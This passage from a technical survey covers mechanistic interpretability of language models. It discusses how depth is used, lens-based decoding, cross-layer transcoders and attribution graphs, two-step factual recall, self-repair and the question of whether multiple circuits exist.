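A deeper model might use its extra layers for new kinds of computation or to spread the same computation over more steps. To find out which, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's residual stream from the small model's. If the extra layers did something new, their results should be hard to predict from any layer of the small model.

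The best matches lay along a diagonal, pairing layers at about the same relative depth in the two models. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model mostly takes smaller steps. The comparison covers only one pair of models. A linear map also compares only the information in two streams, so two models could reach similar representations by different computations.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the analysis to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the point where layers' contributions stop cancelling parts of the residual stream and begin to reinforce it. In the versions trained to follow instructions, this happened 69% to 75% of the way through on grade-school maths, whatever the model's size. Neither harder problems nor training a model to write long chains of reasoning moved the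 point deeper. When they instead used the logit lens to find where predictions approach the final ones, the transition came at 82% to 96% in the same models.

Not every model has this division. Csordás and colleagues found that the early layers of Qwen 3 32B barely build on each other's results from previous tokens. The model begins to combine that information only around layer 40 of 64.

### When the final prediction appears

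Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, studied the same question by decoding a prediction after every layer. They used the tuned lens, a variant of the logit lens that first applies a linear adjustment trained for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time after the first layer, compared with about a third after the last layer. Around 80% of these early predictions later changed. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

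The early "guess" may come from the lens rather than the model. The model does not normally decode its early layers, and the lens is trained to match the final output. If a layer contains little information about the next token, the lens's best prediction is a common word. Gupta and colleagues trained versions of the lens that gave common tokens much less weight, and those tokens still dominated the predictions. This makes a simple bias in the lens less likely, but it does not show that the model itself first predicts a common word and then replaces it.

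The final prediction appeared at different depths for different kinds of token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, words such as "the" ranked first from around layer 5, and nouns and verbs from closer to layer 20. Part of this difference arises because the lens favors common words in early layers, so a default prediction of "the" will be right early whenever the answer is "the".

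Factual answers that span several tokens are harder to explain this way. For three-token answers such as "New York City", Pythia's prediction appeared around layer 27 for the first token, layer 20 for the second and layer 12 for the third. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is easy to predict.

For multiple-choice questions, the valid options became the lens's top predictions in the first half of the model, and the choice between them came later. Gupta and colleagues tested this without the lens. They copied the residual stream at the final position from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into a run on a question with options A to D. When they copied it at an early layer, the output was still one of the four letters, but at later layers it switched fairly sharply to "positive" or "negative". The switch happened close to the layer that the lens had predicted, which is good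 evidence that the two stages are real in this kind of task.

According to both studies of depth, a model uses much of its second half to settle its prediction for the current token. Csordás and colleagues also found, with the logit lens, that the top predictions begin to resemble the final ones around the middle of the model. In both studies, the late layers can still change the answer.

Csordás and colleagues compared easy and hard problems and found that the same layers affected later tokens in both. Gupta and colleagues compared individual tokens and found that predictions of easy ones settle in earlier layers. These results are compatible, because a model can use the same layers for every problem and still settle on "the" in an earlier layer than it settles on a noun. Both results also fit the search's finding that harder questions more often need repeated layers, since a normal run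 cannot repeat a layer, however hard the question is.

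## Graphs of features that write to many later layers

Leaving out a layer removes everything it does, including any parts that don't affect the answer. To isolate the parts that do, researchers need smaller units. Individual neurons in an MLP block are hard to use for this because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

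Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the model's activity with a much larger set of directions, which they call features. The training keeps only a few features active on any one token. Many features then match a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is a network that uses features to imitate an MLP block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

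z = ReLU(Ex + b)

output = Dz + b′

where x is the MLP block's input and z lists the activations of the features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which is a row of E, and a decoder vector, which is a column of D. The encoder vector determines how active the feature is. The feature then adds its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, to the output. Training reduces the squared difference from the real block's output plus a penalty on the sum of the activations.

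This makes connections between features easy to calculate. Suppose a feature in layer 2 has an activation of 3, and the dot product of its decoder vector with the encoder vector of a feature in layer 9 is 0.5. The earlier feature then adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the later feature's input at the same token. Of these two factors, only the activation depends on the prompt. One can also score every token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of its embedding with a feature's encoder vector. For one early feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it seems to respond to surnames, many of them Polish.

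### Features that write to every later layer

When each layer has its own transcoder, nearly the same feature often appears in many layers. The model itself may be part of the reason. In many transformers the residual stream grows larger with depth, and each block normalises the stream before using it, which shrinks early contributions. Later layers may therefore have to repeat a piece of information to keep it readable.

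The AI company Anthropic developed a transcoder that can represent such a series as one feature. In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

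Here x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, a(k) lists the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstructed MLP output of layer ℓ. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to 0. A model with 36 layers needs 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 decoder matrices, while separate transcoders need 36.

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, added up over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

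penalty = λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a)

The sum runs over all features. For each feature, a is its activation and ‖d‖ is the norm of the vector made by concatenating all its decoder vectors. The constants λ and c set the strength and shape of the penalty. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest CLT for the small model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token.

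### Attribution graphs

Substituting the CLT for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run, and add the CLT's reconstruction errors back as constants. The resulting model reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly, but only because the constants make up for the CLT's errors.

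Once these values are fixed, the features interact linearly. An attribution graph shows their interactions on one prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the output logits. The edge from a source feature to a target feature has the weight

a · Σ d(ℓ)ᵀ P e

where a is the source's activation, d(ℓ) is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e is the target's encoder vector. P is the combined effect of the steps on one linear path between them. Each step either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's value and output matrices and by its attention weight. The sum covers every layer that the source writes to before reaching the target, and every linear path from there.

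Suppose the source feature reads at layer 3, has an activation of 2, and writes to layers 3 and 4, while the target feature reads at layer 5. The source's two decoder vectors have dot products of 0.5 and 0.3 with the target's encoder vector along the residual stream. Another path goes through a head with an attention weight of 0.4, and the dot product after applying that head's matrices is 0.5. The edge weight is 2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 2. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its input before the JumpReLU.

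One edge of this graph therefore combines many paths through the original model, all of which skip the MLP features between source and target. The full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour.

### Measuring path length

To calculate how long the paths are, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge weight with its absolute value and rescale the edges so that those into each node add up to 1. They put the results in an adjacency matrix A, in which each row is a target and each column a source. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives A², whose entries add up the strengths of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. A³ does the same for three-edge paths, and the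 total influence over paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose a logit receives 20% of its input from an embedding, 30% from feature f and 50% from feature g. Feature f receives everything from the embedding. Feature g receives 60% from f and 40% from a reconstruction error. The paths from the embedding to the logit are then:

| Path | Edges | Strength |
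|---|---|---|
| Embedding–logit | 1 | 0.2 |
| Embedding–f–logit | 2 | 0.3 |
| Embedding–f–g–logit | 3 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |

The strengths add up to 0.8. This is the replacement score, the share of influence that comes from the prompt through features alone. The other 0.2 starts at the reconstruction error, which nobody can interpret. The average path length is (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.3) / 0.8, or about 2.1 edges.

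For transcoders with 10 million features in total, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with one transcoder per layer. The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark", shows why. The per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 replace this path and write directly to the later layers.

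The replacement score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. The completeness score, which averages the share of each node's input that does not come from errors and gives more weight to influential nodes, was almost the same for both, at 0.80 and 0.78. Most of the CLT's advantage in replacement score could come from having fewer steps at which errors enter. If about 80% of the influence survives each step, the share left at the end is roughly 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 with the CLT and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 with per-layer transcoders. Having fewer steps would raise the score in the same way even if the model itself did not take the shortcut.

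Even a good transcoder can fail on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were reconstruction errors, so the researchers could not trace what caused the model to refuse.

### How closely the replacement follows the model

Without the constant corrections, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the model's top prediction on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

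They then removed features from the original model one at a time and measured how the activations of later features changed. Across 20 prompts, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Some of this agreement comes from the set-up, because the experiment also keeps the attention weights frozen, which makes an effect along a single edge almost certain to match the graph. The real test is whether a change in feature A that reaches feature B goes on to affect feature C.

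A broader test compared, layer by layer, how the same small change affected the original and the replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers, so the graph's predictions are fairly good for a few layers and much worse for long chains. Errors grew slightly faster with per-layer transcoders, perhaps because their paths are longer.

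### When two steps become one

The collapsed Copenhagen chain could be a useful simplification if all seven features have the same function. But Ameisen and colleagues also noticed that in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this, so the CLT gives the wrong mechanism if the original model works this way.

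One can settle such a question only in a model whose mechanism is already known. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses one with hand-set weights that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

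The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, the neurons e and h output 1 and the others output 0, so i = 1. If b changes to 1, both e and i fall to 0. The second layer depends on the results of the first, so cutting the connection between them breaks the model.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features, and none of its second-layer features was active. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs for which the expression is true, and wrote directly to the outputs of both layers. This detection takes only one step. For example, ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) is 1 for the input above and 0 for the other 15. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the outputs perfectly, but they kept both steps.

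#### Why the extra decoders are cheap

The sparsity penalty is lower for one feature that writes to several layers than for several features that each write to one. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1, c is 1, and each decoder vector has a length of 1. If the feature writes to one layer, its penalty is tanh(1) = 0.76 (before multiplying by λ). If it writes to four layers, the joined vector has a length of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, and the penalty is tanh(2) = 0.96. Four separate features that each write to one layer would have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(1) = 3.05.

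Once an early feature is active, writing to three more layers adds only 0.20 to the penalty. A shortcut will often need more features, because it has to list combinations that the model computes step by step. But the penalty applies only to active features, so a long list adds little to the penalty if each input activates just one or two of the features on it.

#### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

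If language models give CLTs the same incentive, early layers should have more active features than later ones. In a CLT that the same researchers trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. When they trained per-layer transcoders in the same way, all layers had similar numbers of active features.

They also compared existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, on several dozen prompts. With the CLT, nearly all of the direct contribution to the top prediction came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the direct contribution rose steadily with depth. Different groups trained the two transcoders, so other differences in training may explain part of this contrast. A concentration in early layers can also be correct, since a model may recognise a concept early and keep it.

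Per-layer and CLT graphs sometimes support different explanations of the same prediction. In the MIT software licence, the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" are followed by "sell". The per-layer graph combines features for lists of present-tense verbs with features for words about selling. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features and appears to show the model retrieving memorised text.

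The researchers generated 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active in the expected places on 11 of them and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing the features changed "sell" to "selling" in the real licence and had a similar effect in an invented one. These results are good evidence that the model represents something general about verb forms that the CLT missed. They are weaker evidence that the model normally uses this representation to complete the licence, because an intervention can also activate a dormant pathway, as Makelov and colleagues describe. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right in this case.

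#### Does a correct shortcut matter?

One reader asked why the collapse matters if a single layer can compute the same function. The researchers replied that a CLT should reveal how the original model solves the task, not just reproduce its outputs.

Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing inputs other than 1 and −1. The example above fails this test. For a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original model has e = 2 and outputs i = 1. Four one-step features like the one above all output 0. The researchers agreed that the test would be useful but thought faithfulness was a stronger requirement. Two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly while using different methods, such as repeated addition and the method taught in school.

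### Attempts to prevent the shortcut

One proposed fix is to penalize each decoder vector separately by adding up their lengths. Writing to four layers would then count as 4 instead of 2 in the penalty. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active features were distributed over the layers. The tanh may be one reason, since it is nearly flat at these values (tanh(2) is 0.96 and tanh(4) is 1.00). The researchers also suggested letting features write only to the next few layers, but they had not tested this.

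Another option is to fix the number of active features in each layer. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B with 360 active features per token. One version had 10 in each of the 36 layers, while the other could distribute the 360 freely. The free version mostly moved features from the last layers to the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, and left only 0.9 in the final layer. It also put more than 10 in some early layers, such as 13.8 in layer 3, although these are easy to reconstruct. It had the higher replacement score, 0.617 compared with 0.577. Zhuo and colleagues did not test whether either version follows the model's own steps. In both, an early feature can still write to every later layer.

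Per-layer transcoders can also learn a mechanism that the model does not have. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), the original model computes the absolute value of each input separately, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, makes up 5% of the training data. Matching the model's computation on this input takes three features, one for each 1. The transcoder instead learns a single feature that detects the whole input and produces its output, which incurs a smaller sparsity penalty.

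To fix this, Olah proposes comparing slopes as well as outputs. In the original model, a small change in the first input affects only the first output, but with the memorising feature it affects all three. Adding the squared difference between the two sets of slopes to the training objective removed the memorising feature in this example. Olah describes the result as preliminary and does not expect the slopes of real models to match perfectly, because superposition blurs them.

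*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 per-layer transcoders for real models and found that many features closely match a single neuron of the original MLP block. In the late layers of most models, these neuron-like features account for around half of all activations or more. They match the block's slopes much better than other features do, and are more likely to reappear when training starts from different random values. In one comparison, about 9,800 of 32,000 features had a close match in another training run, and 7,600 of these were neuron-like. A feature that appears in only one of two training runs may come partly from the transcoder, so a path through it needs a separate test in the original model.

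### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph shows what information a head carries from one token to another, but not why the head attended there. For an induction head, it shows the copied token without the match that led the head to it. In some cases the graph therefore omits the main step of the computation.

Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph, the answer "B" traced back to a feature active on tokens following "(b)", which does not explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. They then found three features that seem to respond to correct options, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. A later head may attend to the option that these features mark and copy its letter, but the researchers stress that much of their explanation is conjecture.

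A missing influence can be easy to overlook when the rest of a graph makes sense. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" seems to have very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly influences where the heads attend.

To include this influence, one could split each attention score into terms, one for each pair of a feature at the position that attends and a feature at the position it attends to. The score of an induction head in an attention-only model splits into four terms in the same way. But with 100 active features at each position, a single head's score for one pair of positions has 10,000 terms. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training CLTs and building these graphs, also freezes attention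 and lists including it as future work.

### Two-step recall: Dallas, Texas, Austin

To complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model might recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a CLT to find out which of these Haiku does.

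In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. The Texas and capital features then activate features that promote "Austin". They also found signs of a shortcut alongside these two steps. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) tend to collapse steps, so the presence of Texas in the graph is stronger evidence that the model uses this intermediate step than its absence would have been that the model doesn't.

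They tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

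These interventions show that the Texas features can determine the answer. They do not measure how much the model normally relies on the shortcut, partly because the researchers often push features well beyond their usual range. The researchers also chose this example from their successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

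#### When "Texas" appears

In November 2026, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, in *MicroLens* (2026), looked for the same two steps in Gemma 3 4B without using a transcoder. They read the residual stream with the logit lens and the J-lens, and then edited it. The model has 34 layers and answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities correctly. These are the median layers at which the state first appeared among a lens's top five words for those questions:

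| Position | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| City, such as "Dallas" | 7 | 22 |
| Final token, "is" | 23 | 25 |

At the final token, the J-lens showed the state before the capital in 92% of cases, and the capital typically appeared around layer 27. No wrong state entered the top five at the city's position. The state is therefore readable at the city's position long before the capital is readable at the final token, as expected from a two-step computation.

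To test whether the model uses this information, Zahedi and colleagues swapped one state for another at the city's position:

h′ = h − (h · t)t + 4|h · t|c

Here h is the residual stream, and t and c are the J-lens directions for Texas and California, scaled to length 1. If the stream has a component of 3 along t, the edit removes it and adds 12 along c. In layer 21, such swaps produced the new state's capital for 92% of 40 pairs, while random edits never did. Swapping city names instead worked for only 65%, which suggests that later tokens depend more on the state than on the city's name.

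The information moves to the final token around layer 25. Up to layer 24, replacing the whole residual stream at "Dallas" with its value from the Oakland prompt changed the answer. From layer 25 on, this had no effect, but replacing the residual stream at the final token changed the answer.

By then, "Texas" is also readable at the final token, but swapping the state there gave the new state's capital for at most 8% of pairs. In the Dallas example, the model answered "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model uses the copy of "Texas" at the city's position, not the one at the final token. Their experiments leave some doubt, because J-lens directions worked well for changing what later tokens read but poorly for edits at the final token. The model may use the state there in a form that the edit does not change.

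For cities outside the United States, the J-lens showed the capital at the final token no later than the country in 77% of cases. This looks like a memorised link from city to capital. But swapping the country at the city's position still gave the new country's capital for 98% of pairs. Either the model identifies the country first and the lens fails to show that order, or the strong edit overrides a shortcut the model normally uses.

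## Whether a behaviour has only one path

A model may have a memorised link from Dallas to Austin as well as a path through Texas. If researchers cut one path and the model still answers "Austin", they might conclude that the path did nothing, when another path had made up for its loss.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers in GPT-2 small's name circuit with averages, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the damaged model to find the heads that now had the most direct influence on the answer, and called the top eight backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied "John".

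They suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards networks that don't depend on any single part. However, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained without dropout.

One study used 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact and took replacement values from other prompts. For each attention or MLP block, it measured the direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer and the total effect, which includes the resulting changes in later blocks. If later blocks build on the block's output, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

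In one example, when the researchers ablated the attention block in layer 18, the attention block in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Some late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the top answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Suppose path A adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", and path B adds 1. When a researcher removes A, a later head makes up 70% of the loss, or 1.4, so the logit falls by only 0.6. Nothing compensates for B, so removing it lowers the logit by 1. Ablation therefore ranks B above A, although A contributes twice as much. A search that keeps only paths with an effect above 0.8 would miss A.

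A fixed correction for self-repair would not solve this. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. The amount of repair varied widely between heads, and even between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the repair more than made up for the effect lost by ablating the head.

### Three explanations for several paths

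Researchers may find several paths for one behaviour because the model really has them, because the intervention produced one of them, or because the search accepts too many different circuits. Different evidence supports each explanation:

| Explanation | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| Real redundancy | Removing both paths does much more damage than the two separate removals added together, whatever the replacement values |
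| Artefact of the intervention | The second path appears with some replacement values but not with others |
| Loose search criterion | The circuits become more alike when they have to match more of the model's behaviour |

More than one explanation can apply to the same result.

#### Are the backup heads real backups?

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that the name circuit is redundant. Setting the three name movers to zero lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the eight backup heads as well lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

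They also scored every other head by how much more its removal mattered once the name movers were gone. A randomly chosen backup head outscored a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time. To check whether removing other, similar heads would have the same effect, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in their effect on the output. When they removed these sets instead, the figure was about 40%, no better than chance. The backup heads therefore seem to compensate specifically for the name movers.

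But a backup need not be inactive until something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components follow the same rule before and after an ablation. They varied the strength of an earlier signal, λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 favours neither answer and −1 is its value on a prompt with the opposite answer. Within this range, the contribution of a later component was roughly

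contribution = own + γλ

where "own" and γ are constants for that component and type of prompt. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −2. The component normally contributes −1, so it works against the answer. With the signal removed (λ = 0), it contributes 1. A researcher who compares only these two runs would think that a backup had switched on.

In four models that judged whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later directions had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, which fits a gradual response better than an abrupt switch. A gradual response is compatible with the evidence for redundancy, because a head that responds this way can still restore the answer.

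Some of the repair happens without any component responding. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the right token's logit is 10 and the head supplies 0.5 of it, removing the head leaves 9.5. If normalisation then scales everything up by 2%, the logit becomes 9.69, so it has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This part of the repair is an artefact of the intervention, and it can be especially large when the head's output is set to zero.

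*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these sources of repair in GPT-2 XL after ten heads are ablated. It attributes 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair to responses from other heads and MLP blocks, and the rest to normalisation and to heads that suppressed the answer less.

Layers also counteract each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of the previous layer's contribution. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. This resembles the gradual response that Ahmad and colleagues describe, but the pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain that model's backup heads.

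### Searching for different circuits on purpose

Backup heads respond to damage, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) claim more broadly in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that even an undamaged model has many different circuits for the same task. They reject the assumption that each task has one special circuit, or nearly one, and call this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis.

Most of their experiments look for sheaves in GPT-2 small. A sheaf is a circuit that can perform the task when every edge outside it carries zero. This test sounds stricter than the usual one, in which the other edges carry averages or counterfactual values.

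The search learns a score for each edge, which determines the probability of keeping it. It minimises

loss = fidelity + λₛ · sparsity + λ꜀ · completeness + λₒ · overlap

where the λs here are weights. The fidelity term penalises wrong answers, and the sparsity term penalises keeping many edges. The completeness term favours sheaves whose removal ruins performance. The overlap term is new. It adds up the probabilities of keeping edges from an earlier sheaf and divides by the total number of edges, so the search looks for a solution elsewhere.

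For the name task, this produced two sheaves:

| | Sheaf A | Sheaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the sheaf alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy is how often the right name scores higher than the repeated one. The sheaves share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges found in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other sets of prompts, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0% and scored between 91.3% and 100%.

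Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms that can each support the task in normal operation. The last row of the table is evidence against this. Removing sheaf A leaves about 93% of sheaf B's edges in place, but the model's accuracy falls to roughly chance. If B were an independent mechanism, the model should still do well. Either B depends on some of the edges it shares with A, or the remaining edges outside B interfere with it.

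The researchers also ran the search 20 times. With random starting points and no overlap penalty, only 20 of the 6,560 edges found in any sheaf were in all of them. With the penalty, it was 11 of 7,382. They take this as evidence against a common core. But 20 random sets of about 1,000 edges would almost certainly share no edge, so the search does repeatedly select a few of the same edges, and the 11 found with the penalty score over 90% on their own.

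#### A circuit with three edges

The smallest sheaf goes from the input to the first MLP block, then into the values of head 10.7, then to the logits. These three edges produce the right name 86.7% of the time.

The sheaf's wiring suggests how it finds the right name. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of names they attend to. In this sheaf, its queries and keys receive no information about the prompt, so it should attend equally to every position. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more. In the full model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers the score of the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the sheaf is accurate but not mechanistically faithful, because it finds the right name by a method the full model does not use.

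Chen and colleagues also argue that none of the three edges is essential. Cutting any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. That drop is puzzling when both cut edges belong to head 10.7, because this head normally lowers the correct name's score.

When the search could not use any of the three edges, it found no circuit for the whole task that scored above 80%. It succeeded only when all the prompts had the names in the same order. But with a fixed order, a circuit can always choose the first name, or always the second, without detecting which name is repeated, so these alternative circuits may solve an easier task.

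#### A stricter criterion makes circuits more alike

The paper's other experiments show that some of the variety comes from a loose criterion. They used edge pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. When circuits for the name task only had to produce the right answer, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the minimum overlap rose to 34.0%. On a task about documentation for Python functions, it rose from 10.9% to 34.4%. Large differences between circuits remained even under the stricter criterion.

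The results also depend on the replacement values. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times on the name task, changing the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. With zeros as replacement values, 302 of the 6,951 edges found in at least one circuit (4%) were in all of them. With counterfactual values, 174 of 608 (29%) were. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that setting neurons to zero and giving them values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

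Chen and colleagues also prove that different circuits must exist under certain assumptions, such as edges that contribute approximately linearly and no normalisation. If the right token's logit leads by 4, any circuit that changes each logit by less than 2 gives the same answer. A large model has so many possible sets of edges that very different ones can stay within this limit. The proof shows only that these circuits give the right answer, not that the model uses them, so it mainly supports the explanation that the criterion is loose. The same caution applies to the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found for facts.

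### Consistency and specificity

If a task has one circuit, that circuit should recur across prompts. Li and Subramani tested this on 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks. They took the 10% of components with the highest scores on each prompt as that prompt's circuit. They then defined the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

They measured consistency as the share of a per-prompt circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, and specificity as the extra accuracy lost when they removed that circuit instead of another task's. With EAP-IG, the results were:

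| Units | Consistency (median) | Specificity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent partly because they include components used across tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but mostly different neurons appear for each prompt. The model may use different neurons each time, or the scores may be too noisy to identify the same ones.

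The choice of method mattered more than the choice of task. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared, on average, 56% of the components in either one. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP shared only 23%. The model does not change when a researcher switches methods, so redundancy alone cannot explain this difference. The two methods must be selecting for different things or making different errors.

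Standard methods can also hide variety, such as the clusters that Franco and colleagues found for different name orders. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that averaging scores over all of a task's prompts always produces a single circuit.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits produced by different but defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable. Because circuits with different edges might still behave the same way, comparing their behaviour on new inputs is a better test of interchangeability than counting shared edges.

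### Values that a model represents but may not use

An arithmetic task makes it easier to tell which of several possible routes a model uses, because researchers know what the intermediate steps could be. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. D gives the digit's position, counting from 0 on the right. The answer is

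⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

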